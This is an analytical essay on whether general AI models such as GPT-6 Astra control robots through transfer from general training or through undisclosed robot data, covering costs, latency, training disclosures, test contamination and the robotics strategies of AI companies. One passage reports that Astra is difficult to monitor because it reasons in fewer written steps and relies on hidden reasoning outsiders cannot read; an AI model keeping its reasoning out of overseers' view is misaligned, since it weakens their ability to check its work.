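Toropov's October 2026 trial for Toloka shows what a fairly simple job costs on a real two-armed robot. In the harder of its two tests, the robot had to put one of three objects, specified by name, into the right one of two containers. Toropov tested each method on the same 20 scenes. Astra succeeded in 90% of them when it steered the arms from camera images, at about $5 an episode.

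A classical system, which detected the objects, built a 3D scene and planned a path, succeeded 30% of the time. Astra had written that system too, which Toropov describes as a couple of evenings' work for one engineer. The system was good at finding the right object but failed on almost every unusual shape, such as a clamp, because its rules had to cover each case in advance.

Toloka sells training data, so it had no obvious interest in showing that a robot can manage without it. A gap of 12 scenes in 20 is also too large to plausibly be chance. But the program Astra beat was quickly written, and no trained robot model took part, so the trial doesn't show that Astra would beat a VLA trained for the job.

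Failures cost money too, so the useful figure is

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* estimates cost at about $1 per million tokens. The rate is that low because about 98% of the tokens were text and images that the provider had already processed and charged for at a discount. The proportion was almost the same in Galbot's RoboDojo trials, so the rule should fit them fairly well. Together with Playground's estimate for the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, this gives:

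| Test | Cost per attempt | Success | Cost per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toloka, harder test | $5 | 90% | $5.60 |
| Galbot, ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra with π0.5 | $12 | 48% | $26 |
| Galbot, same tasks, Astra alone | $23 | 26% | $87 |
| Playground, hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks | $11.50 | 10% | $115 |

Playground estimates that one of those hardest tasks takes about 30 minutes per success. It projects 3 minutes and $12 within a year if the pace since September continues, but only a 2.5-fold improvement at the slower two-year pace. Both projections assume that the model fails less often, not that it runs faster or more cheaply. Fewer failures can't reduce the cost per success below the cost of one attempt, about $11.50, so any further saving has to come from cheaper tokens or fewer of them.

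A small model on the robot costs far less to run. Suppose its computer costs $2,000, lasts for 10,000 hours of work and draws 100 watts, and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. An hour then costs 22 cents, and a three-minute task about 1 cent, several hundred times less than Toloka's $5. But if collecting the demonstrations and training the model costs $10,000, the small model becomes cheaper only after about 2,000 runs. A factory cell that repeats one three-minute task without a break reaches that number in just over four days, while a household robot with a new request every hour may never repeat any task that often. Trained models are therefore cheaper for repetitive work, even if a general model can do the same job.

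### On board or in the cloud

Most of these delays come from the model, but distance sets a limit too. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a robot needs a command every 12 milliseconds, each based on its latest sensor readings, the signal must make a round trip in that time. The data centre can then be at most 1,200 km away, even if the model and the network add no delay. Real networks add delay, and the amount varies. Controlling a walking robot's joints from a distant data centre is therefore likely to remain impractical however fast models become. A network delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for an arm that gets a new target every second.

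Connections also fail. One that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, so a robot that can't safely stop and wait would need the small local model that Williams mentions.

Robots need some local software in any case. The Robot Report points out that a control system on the robot has to convert a model's output into motion that stays within the safety limits of its workplace.

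### Ways around the delay

The most direct remedy is to make general models answer faster, which requires no embodied training. In XDOF's Ember-0 trials, 量子位 reports, the average delay fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. If delay kept shrinking at that rate, it would fall below one second in about a year and reach 12 milliseconds in just under three years. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, but large gains are possible in principle. Nvidia's researchers made DreamZero about 38 times faster, although part of that gain came from changing how they trained it.

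Skipping the reasoning might also save time with little loss of skill. In Anthropic's tests, a larger reasoning budget made little difference to most results, though Claude Mythos Preview's navigation score rose from 40 to 54 between its lowest and highest adaptive settings. Those models predate Astra, which may depend more on its reasoning. Greater speed also would not have fixed Astra's poor performance at walking and turning the cylinder.

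Longer action chunks keep the arm moving for longer between decisions. If a model takes ten seconds to decide and each chunk also lasts ten seconds, the robot can carry out one chunk while the model plans the next, so the arm never stops. But the robot then starts each chunk ten seconds after the picture the model based it on, and finishes it twenty seconds after. That delay is acceptable for carrying a box across an empty table but too long for catching the cup. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that varying the length of the chunk improved success and reduced the number of calls to the model. Longer chunks also require no robot training, but they work only when little unexpected happens.

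A general model can instead write a controller that runs without it. To insert a plug, the program might lower the gripper until the force exceeds 5 newtons, stop, and try again a millimetre to the left. The program checks the force hundreds of times a second, so it can respond quickly even if the model took a minute to write it. This avoids embodied training as long as someone can state the rule. Several models wrote programs that balanced a robot dog for nearly two seconds, so that task evidently can be reduced to a rule. The approach can fail when a model can't foresee every case, as it did with Toloka's clamps.

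If no one can state the rule, the language model can train a small network to learn one by trial and error. Berman and colleagues gave models up to four hours to do this for standing tasks with simulated legged robots, running up to 32 simulations in parallel. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies most consistently. The researchers capped each network at 200,000 parameters, so computing one command takes roughly 400,000 additions and multiplications. At 83 commands a second, that is about 33 million operations a second, which a phone can easily handle. This approach removes the delay but brings back embodied training, because the small network learns by acting through a simulated robot. That training needs no human operator, and perhaps eventually no robotics engineer, but it does need a simulator that models contact accurately.

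Distillation brings embodied training back too. Here the slow general model acts as a teacher, and software records what the robot sensed and which movement the teacher chose. After the failures have been thrown out, a small network, the student, learns to give the same answers:

loss = average of ‖student's movement − teacher's movement‖²

Once a robot model has been trained on a general model's demonstrations, it can run without the general model and so avoid its pauses. Galbot used 100 demonstrations per task to train π0.5 for robot hands. Getting 100 successful examples from a general model would cost about $560 at Toloka's price and $11,500 at Playground's price for the hardest tasks. Human operators might well be cheaper for now, but a general model can work overnight and in many simulations at once.

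A student trained on real-time recordings would learn no reflexes, because a teacher that acts every ten seconds never catches a slipping mug. In a paused simulator, however, the teacher could spend 40 seconds on a slip that lasts a twentieth of a second, and the student could learn to give the same response in milliseconds. This would work only if the teacher found the right response. That may be realistic for catching a mug, but when turning a cylinder in the fingers, Astra did almost nothing worth copying, even with time paused.

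## Whether the success is transfer or hidden robot training

Wang Xingxing said that Unitree had not trained GPT-6 Astra at all before connecting it to a robot that painted and cleaned its own brush. His statement does not cover what OpenAI did before it released the model, and outsiders can see only part of that work.

"Without embodied training" can therefore be true of a customer even if the developer trained the model on robot data. Astra must have learned something about robots, because anyone who collects trillions of words from the web also collects robotics papers, control software and manuals for robot arms. But if it also trained on records that pair a robot's sensor readings with its next movement, or practised moving a real or simulated robot, its success partly confirms the view that robots need robot data. A company without such data then couldn't expect to match Astra just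 by building a better chatbot.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

The fullest account of training data is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It left the box for other kinds of data unticked and named no robot recordings or simulators.

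The empty box does not rule out robot training. RT-2 represents robot movements as strings of whole numbers, so a robot recording could be listed as video and text. OpenAI also lists private datasets from unnamed third parties, material that it and its vendors created for "a wide variety of tasks", and synthetic data for fields in which real data is scarce. Any of these could include robot data. OpenAI may also train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex. An engineer who debugged a robot program in Codex could have supplied a record of commands and results without anyone at OpenAI planning to collect one. The form also has no heading for environments in which a model practises by trial and error.

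OpenAI's other documents add little. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets" and reinforcement learning that teaches OpenAI's models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. In the launch announcement, OpenAI refers to "targeted training for professional environments" and gives results for computer use and design software, but none for robots. If OpenAI had trained the model to move robot arms, it would have had good reason to advertise the results, so their absence is modest evidence that robot control was not a goal.

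Even less is known about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional documents, computer use, code and cybersecurity, but none on robotics. The EU form covers Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but OpenAI doesn't say there whether GPT-6.2 is one of them.

### The San Francisco laboratory

OpenAI had robot data it could have used. It began to rebuild its robotics team in January 2025, according to The Decoder. The next month it began setting up a data-collection laboratory in San Francisco, according to iFeng's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which credits Business Insider. By January 2026 about 100 people worked there in three shifts, steering Franka arms with 3D-printed controllers. They started with tasks such as putting a rubber duck in a cup and moved on to folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster.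 OpenAI planned a second laboratory in Richmond, California. In March it leased 200,000 square feet in the Bay Area for robotics, 徐 reports.

A laboratory of that size collects data quickly. If each of the 100 people worked 40 hours a week and half of that time produced usable recordings, they would collect 2,000 hours a week and pass the 10,000 hours behind π0 in five weeks. The usable share is a guess, but even if it were one-tenth, they would need only about six months. Astra's training data ends no later than 6 August 2026, and by then OpenAI probably owned enough robot recordings to make a difference.

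There is reason to doubt that OpenAI trained Astra on the laboratory's recordings. According to iFeng, OpenAI told Fortune that its researchers began the year thinking video generators such as Sora were an important route to capable robots, and that it changed course after Astra and other general models turned out to be able to control robots directly. That ability would have been less surprising if the recordings had been a large part of Astra's training. This is OpenAI's own account, though its decision to reorganise is consistent with it.

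The laboratory's choice of tasks allows a rough check. A model that had learned mainly from those recordings should do best with a Franka arm and be fairly good with cloth. Xu Huazhe found in September that Astra couldn't fold clothes, but it painted with an SO-101, put blocks in bowls with YAM arms, and sorted objects with the two-armed Trossen robot that Toropov used. The check isn't conclusive, because folding is difficult enough that a model might fail at it even after training. GPT-6.2 Astra fits the laboratory's tasks slightly better, since it was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in XDOF's trials, but one task is far too little evidence for an accusation.

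### Four places the skill could have come from

Robot recordings are only one candidate. Astra might have learned to move an arm from text and code about robots, from ordinary pictures and video, or from simulators and 3D design software. Each source should leave its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses when the conditions change:

| Source | On a new robot | With new objects | In a new simulator |
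| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text and code about robots | Little loss if the prompt explains the arm's units and axes | Little loss if people have written about such objects | Little loss once the model knows the commands |
| Pictures and video | Recognizes the scene, but has to learn what each command does | Little loss | Some loss if the images look artificial |
| Simulators and 3D software | Little loss if the arm is a common type | Loss with cloth, liquids and anything else that is hard to simulate | Loss if the physics differs, and probably a further loss on real robots |
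| Robot recordings | Large loss until the model adapts | Loss if the object requires a movement that nobody recorded | Loss if the camera views or commands differ |

Training on text explains a surprising amount about Astra's results. It would account for Astra doing better with contact forces written as numbers than with pictures from touch sensors. It also fits Astra's partial success with reversed axes, since a change of coordinates is easy to state in words.

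Video is a weaker candidate for hidden robot training than the figure of a million hours suggests. OpenAI describes the audiovisual part of the training as content "used through captions, transcripts, metadata, or related text representations". If that applies to most of it, Astra was trained on far less motion than a video generator is. That would also help explain why adding video frames of a demonstration without recorded movements did not raise Astra's overall success in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

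Astra clearly knows simulators. 机器之心 reports that Lingxiao Guo gave it footage of a real robot from several cameras, along with the recorded movements. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene, worked out the physical parameters and produced a working copy in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. It must have seen a lot of MuJoCo code to do this. But learning to program a simulator is ordinary software training, and a model can learn geometry by designing a gearbox on a screen, without any robot. If OpenAI had rewarded the model for moving simulated arms, that would be embodied training, even if the company called it something else. Astra's success with a real block and bowl at least shows that its skill isn't confined to simulators.

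Models that learn from robot recordings tend to be narrow, as ETHRC's test of GR00T N1.6 showed. Astra, by contrast, worked with arms from several makers, and Williams mentions that someone had it drive a car in a parking lot. Both this range and its RoboDojo results suggest transfer rather than hidden robot training. On RoboDojo, Astra led on open-ended instructions while the trained policies led on precision and long sequences, roughly the reverse of what heavy robot training would produce.

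A small amount of robot data would be harder to detect, and small amounts can matter. iFeng reports that Nvidia's GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks that it hadn't been trained to do on the robot used in the test. After five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of data, it succeeded 95% of the time. But those demonstrations showed the exact tasks in the test, so a few minutes of unrelated recordings in Astra's training would probably have helped much less.

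### Whether the models had seen the tests

A model can also score well because the test was in its training data, which is known as contamination. For a robot test, the training data might have included the program that sets up each scene, a script that solves it, or recorded demonstrations.

OpenAI checked for a similar problem in cybersecurity by building a new test from software flaws of the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% on the old test to 39.0% on the new one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, so contamination of the old test may not explain the whole drop. Astra's lead held on the new test, but the old scores made both models look much closer to perfect than they were.

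The first Astra can't have seen much of RoboDojo in training, because OpenAI's web crawl ended around May 2026 and the test opened in July. Some exposure is possible, since other training data could date from as late as 6 August. But exposure doesn't guarantee success. General models did badly on LIBERO under direct control, although that test had been public for about three years.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, about four months after RoboDojo's tasks and demonstrations became public. iFeng reports that in Anthropic's own run of the simulated tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, Fable 5.1 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. The jump between the two Claude versions could come from better spatial reasoning, or from training with robots or on tasks that resemble the test. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training general models for robots. The lower scores from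 September are therefore better evidence of transfer than the higher ones from November.

### Explanations offered in public

In the launch announcement's figures, robot skill doesn't closely track general ability, as it should if transfer simply grew as models became larger and more capable. On Artificial Analysis' index of overall ability, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Yet in Robocurve's trials, Sol missed about twice as many of its grasps as Astra, and Fable 5.1 put the block in the bowl less than half as often as Astra. Astra's advantage over Sol was much larger on tests of computer use and computer-aided design than on the overall index. If robot skill is transfer, it seems to come mostly from spatial skill and from working in a loop of looking and acting, rather than from everything that makes a model good at law or chemistry. The results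 depend on the test, though, since Fable 5.1 was only about two points behind Astra in Anthropic's RoboDojo run.

Reasoning before acting may be necessary for Astra to turn spatial skill into movement, but something else must have changed as well. A model that can work out why its gripper closed on nothing can correct the next attempt, as Astra did when it pushed the T-shaped block into place. But earlier models also reasoned, and GPT-5.5 almost always failed on RoboDojo with the same software as Astra. In Anthropic's tests, a larger reasoning budget mostly made little difference.

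The AI researcher Will Depue has suggested that OpenAI changed its method in a way outsiders don't know about, and there are hints that it did. OpenAI says that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, and it says in the announcement that Astra is difficult to monitor partly because it can solve problems with fewer written steps. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, according to ARC Prize, and 99.9% with OpenAI's set-up, which also preserved reasoning that outsiders can't read, so some of Astra's ability evidently depends on that hidden reasoning.

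A secret method at a single company is harder to reconcile with its rivals' results. By October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 had the two best scores in Robocurve's trials on real arms. Google and Anthropic would have had to find the same method, or another that worked as well, within weeks. Depue's suggestion also fits almost any answer to the question about data, because adding robot practice to the training would itself be a change of method.

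Adam Karvonen, another AI researcher, attributes the success to the tasks being so simple that any competent operator with a joystick could do them. Ordinary software handles the joints, so the model only has to decide where the gripper should go next. This explanation fits the easy successes with blocks and bowls. It also makes success without robot data less surprising, since a person who has never touched a robot can learn to steer one fairly quickly.

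However, people with hand controllers can do far more than Astra. Operators recorded the laundry folding that π0 learned from, and someone with a joystick could surely fit a round puzzle piece into its slot more often than Astra's 2 times in 20. The simplicity of the tasks also can't explain why earlier general models failed at them. And a competent operator has spent a lifetime using hands and eyes, which is the experience Moravec thought would be hardest for machines to acquire. If a model trained mostly on text and pictures can replace that operator even on easy tasks, a good deal of its ability has transferred.

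### Experiments with known training data

When researchers choose the training data themselves, they can measure what each part of it contributes. In 2023, Driess, Xia and colleagues, in *PaLM-E*, joined Google's PaLM language model to image encoders and trained the result on robot tasks together with pictures and text from the web. PaLM represents each word as a list of numbers. An encoder turned each camera image, or each reading of where objects were, into lists of the same length, which took their place in the sentence among the words:

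input at position i = γ(wᵢ) for a word w, or φ(O)ᵢ for part of an observation O

Here γ looks up the list for a word and φ is the encoder. Since the same network then processed everything, it could use whatever it had learned from captioning photographs when it planned for a robot.

Driess and colleagues found that this joint training produced better results on robot tasks than training on each task separately, and that the model could learn some tasks from a handful of examples. Larger versions also forgot less of their language ability during robot training. But existing vision-language models trained only on ordinary questions about pictures could not solve the robot planning problems directly. PaLM-E wrote instructions in words and separate policies made the movements, so the transfer was to planning, in a model that had also trained on robot data.

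Later studies came closer to testing movement itself. In Physical Intelligence's 2025 tests of π0.5, the web data helped mainly with unfamiliar kinds of objects. In Nvidia's 2026 study, the larger version of DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the smaller one after both were trained on the same robot recordings, so a bigger network that had learned more from web video gained more from those recordings.

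All of these models trained on robot data, so the experiments measure how much general training adds to it. The claim about Astra is that general training is enough without any robot data. In the *CaP-X* study, a small language model that usually failed to stack cubes with a real arm usually succeeded after practising robot tasks in simulation. If a much larger model had similar practice during its training, the results could look like transfer to outsiders.

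### An experiment that could decide it

A developer could settle the question by training four models of the same size with the same amount of computing. Two would get full general training, and two would get far fewer pictures and far less code and text. One model in each pair would also train on robot recordings and simulated robot practice, which the developer would filter out of the other model's training data as thoroughly as possible.

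| | No robot training | Robot training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor general training | A | C |
| Full general training | B | D |

If each letter stands for a model's success rate, B − A measures transfer, and D − B measures what robot training adds to a good general model. Suppose A scored 5% and D scored 45%. If B scored 40%, nearly all of the skill would come from transfer. If B scored 10%, the first Astra's results would be hard to explain without hidden robot training. Comparing D − C with B − A would also show whether general training helps more once a model has some robot data, as the PaLM-E and π0.5 results suggest. Another pair of models, one trained with simulators and 3D software and one without, could separate the effect of those tools from that of text and pictures.

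The developer should then test the models on an arm with unusual proportions, with newly made objects, and in a simulator written after training ended, so that no model could have seen the test. With success rates around 40%, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 376

attempts per model. The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. XDOF already runs 480 attempts for each model it tests, so the robot trials would be the easy part.

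Training the models would cost far more. Small models would be cheaper, but GPT-5.5 scored only 0.9% on RoboDojo, so small models without robot training might all score close to zero, and comparing them would teach us nothing. OpenAI could instead take a partly trained version of Astra and finish training two copies, one with the suspect data and one without. That would be much cheaper, but it couldn't measure the effect of anything the model had learned before that point.

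Outsiders can only compare how far performance drops when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale by reversing axes and turning cameras upside down, with eight tasks per fault. A stronger test would give Astra and a model with known robot training the same unfamiliar arm, the same explanation of its controls and the same few practice movements. If Astra's performance dropped much less, that would favour transfer, although it wouldn't rule out a little robot data in Astra's training.

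Whether the success comes from transfer or hidden robot training is probably easier to settle for the first Astra than it will be for its successors. Shao reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers onto other teams in November, and that the people who worked on robot learning now work in the group that builds its general models.

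## What the answer means for the order of AI companies

Most rankings of AI companies compare their general models on tests of reasoning, programming and similar work. Whether such a ranking also holds for robotics depends on transfer. The argument has six steps:

1. Tests of general models show which companies make the best ones. This is a factual claim, though the order can change within weeks.
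2. If general ability carries over to robots, a company that improves its general model also gets a better robot model. This is a factual claim too, and the disputed one.
3. The order of general-model makers then extends to robotics. This follows only if "leading" means having the best model. Other companies could still have the most robots at work or earn the most from them.
4. If general ability does not carry over, the skill has to come from robot data, world models or access to machines, and companies that have these may lead in robotics instead. This is factual, whichever meaning of "leading" one chooses.
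5. Robotics is a large enough part of AI to affect who leads in AI as a whole. No test can settle this, because it depends on what people count as AI and how much weight they give each part.
6. So if general ability does not carry over, a ranking based on language-model tests misstates who leads in AI. Anyone who cares only about software can avoid this conclusion by rejecting step 5.

If general ability transfers to robots, the same few companies may lead in robotics, but not necessarily in the same order. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had a higher overall score than GPT-6 Astra but was much worse at putting a block in a bowl.

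Which company leads today depends on what "leading" means. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Playground's combined index of robot tests in November, but most published uses of Astra on robots are tests and demonstrations. Skild, which makes specialised robot models, has hundreds of robots running in factories, according to Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*. *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached that annual rate within ten months of its launch. Its rival Physical Intelligence has no revenue yet but is in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. Investors valued Skild at $14 billion in January, so they may soon value Physical Intelligence more highly despite its lack of revenue. Valuations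 are therefore a poor guide to who leads today.

### OpenAI's first attempt at robotics

OpenAI has changed its mind about robots several times. 宋 recounts that in 2016, soon after its founding, OpenAI listed a robot that could do basic housework among its research goals. Its researchers trained policies in simulation, where they could run many experiments at once without breaking anything. In 2018, a robot hand called Dactyl turned a block in its fingers, and in October 2019 it did the same with a Rubik's cube.

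To prepare the hand for the real world, the researchers kept changing the friction, weights and other physical properties in the simulation. The real hand kept working when they put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a toy giraffe. A separate program worked out how to solve the cube, and Dactyl only had to carry out the turns. Astra has almost the opposite strengths. It plans well, but in Galbot's trials it could hardly turn a cylinder in a robot hand's fingers.

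OpenAI stopped this work in 2020, but outsiders didn't learn that the team was gone until cofounder Wojciech Zaremba discussed it on a podcast in 2021. He mentioned the shortage of robot data and said there were faster routes to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-like abilities in all areas). GPT-3, released in 2020, had shown how much language models improved with more training.

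For a while, OpenAI relied on other companies to build robots. It led a funding round for the Norwegian robot maker 1X in March 2023 and took part in Figure's $675 million round in February 2024. It also agreed to develop models for Figure's humanoids. A month later, Figure showed a robot that answered questions while it handed over an apple and put away dishes.

The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure said it would develop its own models. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot's AI and hardware have to come from the same company. 宋 notes that splitting them is difficult in practice because a robot's failures happen on the hardware maker's side, but the model's developer needs records of them for the next round of training. The two companies therefore have to agree on who collects the data and how to use it.

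### The second attempt

Accounts differ on when OpenAI restarted its own robotics work. Shao says it rebuilt a stand-alone team in 2024, while The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the rebuilding from January 2025. They probably count different events as the restart. OpenAI was hiring robotics researchers in 2024, and in November of that year it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware at Apple and Meta, to lead robotics and consumer hardware. The data-collection laboratory in San Francisco and job advertisements for work on sensors and mechanical parts followed in early 2025.

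Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. On 31 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that "OpenAI Robotics" was hiring. *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026) lists openings in hardware, systems, operations and machine learning. Altman said the team had grown out of world-simulation research led by Aditya Ramesh. In the short term, he wanted robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure, and eventually he wanted everyone to have a personal robot.

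宋 counts 166 days from that announcement to the report that the team was gone. The episode was less impulsive than this makes it seem, because the laboratory had been running for more than a year by May.

OpenAI's robotics plans kept growing until autumn. iFeng reports that Business Insider counted 11 robotics openings at the company in May and 27 in September, some with base salaries of up to $500,000. In January, OpenAI had also invited American manufacturers to offer parts including motors and gearboxes. It planned to choose suppliers in 2027, the same year Altman expected to show a humanoid.

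### Why OpenAI merged the team

On 13 November 2026, Shao reported in Fortune that OpenAI had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. The researchers now report to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams moved to a larger division under Greg Brockman, the president. OpenAI still had a booth reserved that week at the CoRL conference in Austin, but Shao found it empty.

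OpenAI confirmed the reorganisation but denied that it was giving up on robotics. A spokesperson said that the change was meant to speed up robotics work, and that robotics remained part of the company's long-term plans. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that robotics research was continuing and that 15 jobs in the field were open, 钟宸 reports. OpenAI had more than 800 openings in all. Unlike in 2020, OpenAI disbanded the team without stopping the research.

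OpenAI's stated reason was that Astra and other general models had made its planned route through video models such as Sora seem unnecessary. According to 宋, OpenAI had planned to build up physical intuition in a video model and then distil it into a robot policy. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" and now treats it as one more use of a general model, like legal or financial work.

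Cost-cutting is a rival explanation. OpenAI's operating loss reportedly reached $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, and it is preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman told employees in 2025 to drop "side quests", and the company has since abandoned Sora to free up computing power for its main products. Money was a concern in robotics before Astra came out. In May, according to iFeng, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had considered separating robotics and consumer hardware from OpenAI so that they could raise money from outside investors. He decided against it, partly because OpenAI might still have had to include their losses in its accounts.

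The two explanations are compatible, and 宋 thinks both probably played a part. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to save money, it might have been expected to cut hardware first, but it kept the hardware staff and says it is still developing a humanoid. On the other hand, the number of open robotics jobs fell from 27 in September to 15 in November. OpenAI may have filled some of them, or Business Insider and Schnurr may have counted differently. OpenAI has not disclosed the new budget or its plans for the laboratory, and either would be better evidence than the job count.

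The merger also doesn't show that OpenAI considers robot data unnecessary. A company that wanted to train its next general model on robot recordings would have good reason to put its robotics researchers in the group that trains general models. The Decoder had suggested that the real reason OpenAI returned to robotics might be to get training data. Closing the laboratory would suggest that OpenAI expects general training to be enough. If OpenAI expands the laboratory instead, it could come to lead in robotics by paying for robot data.

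OpenAI's 2020 decision to leave robotics for language models was enormously successful, but that is limited evidence that its latest judgement is right. As 宋 points out, this is a different decision, made six years later.

### Where the other companies stand

A company's prospects depend on what it already has besides a general model. The last column below covers the case where robots need robot data, an explicit world model, or both.

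| Company | Position in autumn 2026 | If general ability carries over | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, a robot-data laboratory, a humanoid planned for 2027 | Among the leaders | Has to catch up, with plenty of money |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon, Genie 3, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Among the leaders | Among the leaders |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, mainly tests and demonstrations in robotics | Among the leaders | Has little to build on |
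| Tesla | The humanoid Optimus, a car business | Can still sell machines, but its robot data is worth less | Strong if its robots produce useful data |
| Figure | Humanoids, its own Helix model, plans to use up to 100,000 GPUs | Can still sell machines, but its own model is worth less | Strong |
| Physical Intelligence | π models for rent, no revenue | Its main product loses much of its value | Strong |
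| Skild | $100 million in annual revenue, robots in factories | Its main product loses value, but it keeps its customers | Strong |
| Nvidia | Chips, the robot model GR00T 2, the world model Cosmos 3 | Sells chips to the leaders | Sells chips to the leaders |

Google DeepMind has the safest position, because it works on all three approaches and can combine them. On 10 November, it described a trial with Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, at Mercedes factories in Germany and Hungary. The robot took metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One Gemini model followed the process and assessed its progress, while Gemini Robotics 2.5, which was trained on robot actions, controlled the arms and hands. iFeng reports a success rate of 96%.

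That result is closer to useful work than most demonstrations with general models, but a factory would need better. A robot that handled one bracket a minute would fail more than twice an hour. Google did not disclose the running costs or how often the robot broke down over longer periods. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the robot had improved markedly after several weeks of additional training, which supports the view that trained policies still matter.

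Anthropic depends much more than Google on general ability carrying over to robots. On 9 November, it showed Claude controlling a robot arm to solve a Rubik's cube, unscrew a bottle cap and paint. Claude could become valuable to robot makers if general models keep improving. If they stop improving at tasks that need contact and precision, Anthropic would need recordings, simulators or a partner, while Google could fall back on models it has already trained.

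Figure is making the opposite bet. Its agreement with the cloud company Nscale covers up to 100,000 GPUs (the processors used to train AI) for its robot models. The agreement doesn't guarantee that Figure will have enough data to train on, but the company can collect recordings from its own robots, as Tesla can with Optimus. Elon Musk compares training Optimus to raising a toddler, which fits the view that robots learn by acting.

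Skild has customers, but it hasn't yet shown that its newest model, S1, works for them. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reports that the company tested S1 at Nvidia's factory in Houston and plans to deploy it by 2027. Skild says S1 can learn a complex task from one video and cuts training time to hours. Skild's current revenue presumably comes mostly from earlier software.

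The specialised companies have much less money than the general-model makers. Robotics and physical AI start-ups raised $27.6 billion in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, according to *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (O'Shei, 2026). OpenAI lost about two-fifths of the 2025 total in one quarter. If general ability carries over to robots, robotics benefits from everything that OpenAI and its rivals spend on chatbots and coding agents, and start-ups have to compete with models that customers outside robotics largely paid for. Isola similarly writes that specialised approaches "do not have the buildout" of language models.

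The big companies have also hedged by investing in the start-up Physical Intelligence. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) names OpenAI among its backers, and Dina adds CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. If specialised models win after all, these owners of general models would share in the profit but would not lead the field.

Nvidia does well in either case, but its mix of sales would change. In the future Isola describes, robots rely on large data centres and need no new processors on board. Small trained models each need less computing, but every robot needs a processor or a connection to one. Nvidia also gives robot companies a way to adapt a model with little computing. iFeng reports that GR00T 2 needed only about 30 minutes of further training on a single graphics card to learn from five demonstrations of each new task.

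### Who profits from a model that anyone can rent

A general model can be the best robot controller without making its developer the leader in robotics. Unitree connected Astra to its robots without owning any part of the model, and Unitree's competitors can do the same. Robot makers might then keep most of the profit from robots.

How much the model's developer can charge depends on the next-best model:

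highest price of the better model = price of its rival + extra value of the better model

Suppose a completed task is worth $1 to a factory and a failed one is worth nothing. One model succeeds in 80% of attempts and costs 5 cents per attempt, so the factory gains an average of 75 cents per attempt. A second model that succeeds in 90% of attempts can cost up to 15 cents before the factory would do better with the first. If the first model also reaches 90%, the factory has no reason to pay the extra 10 cents for the second.

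Leads among general models have been short, and the best two were practically tied in Robocurve's October trials. Switching is also fairly easy, since Robocurve connected nine models to the same arms in the same way. This favours robot makers that rent the models, though competition among them may pass most of the benefit on to their customers through lower prices.

For now, there is often little profit to divide, because the fees for running the model can exceed what most people would pay for the task. In Nvidia's simulated trials of tasks such as putting an object in a box, the best version of the Astra agent used about 30.9 million tokens for each task it completed, which iFeng puts at $36.40 in fees.

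Developers of general models could keep more of the gains by building their own robots, as OpenAI intends to, or by reserving their best models for partners. They may also learn from how robot makers use their models. Physical Intelligence says that the more customers use its models, the more it learns about how to improve them. A general-model company could build up the physical data it lacks without owning a robot if its contracts allowed it to train on customers' robot sessions.

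The objection also applies to specialised models, because robot makers can rent those too, for example through Physical Intelligence's rental service. The objection therefore means that the company with the best model won't necessarily earn the most, whichever view of transfer is right.

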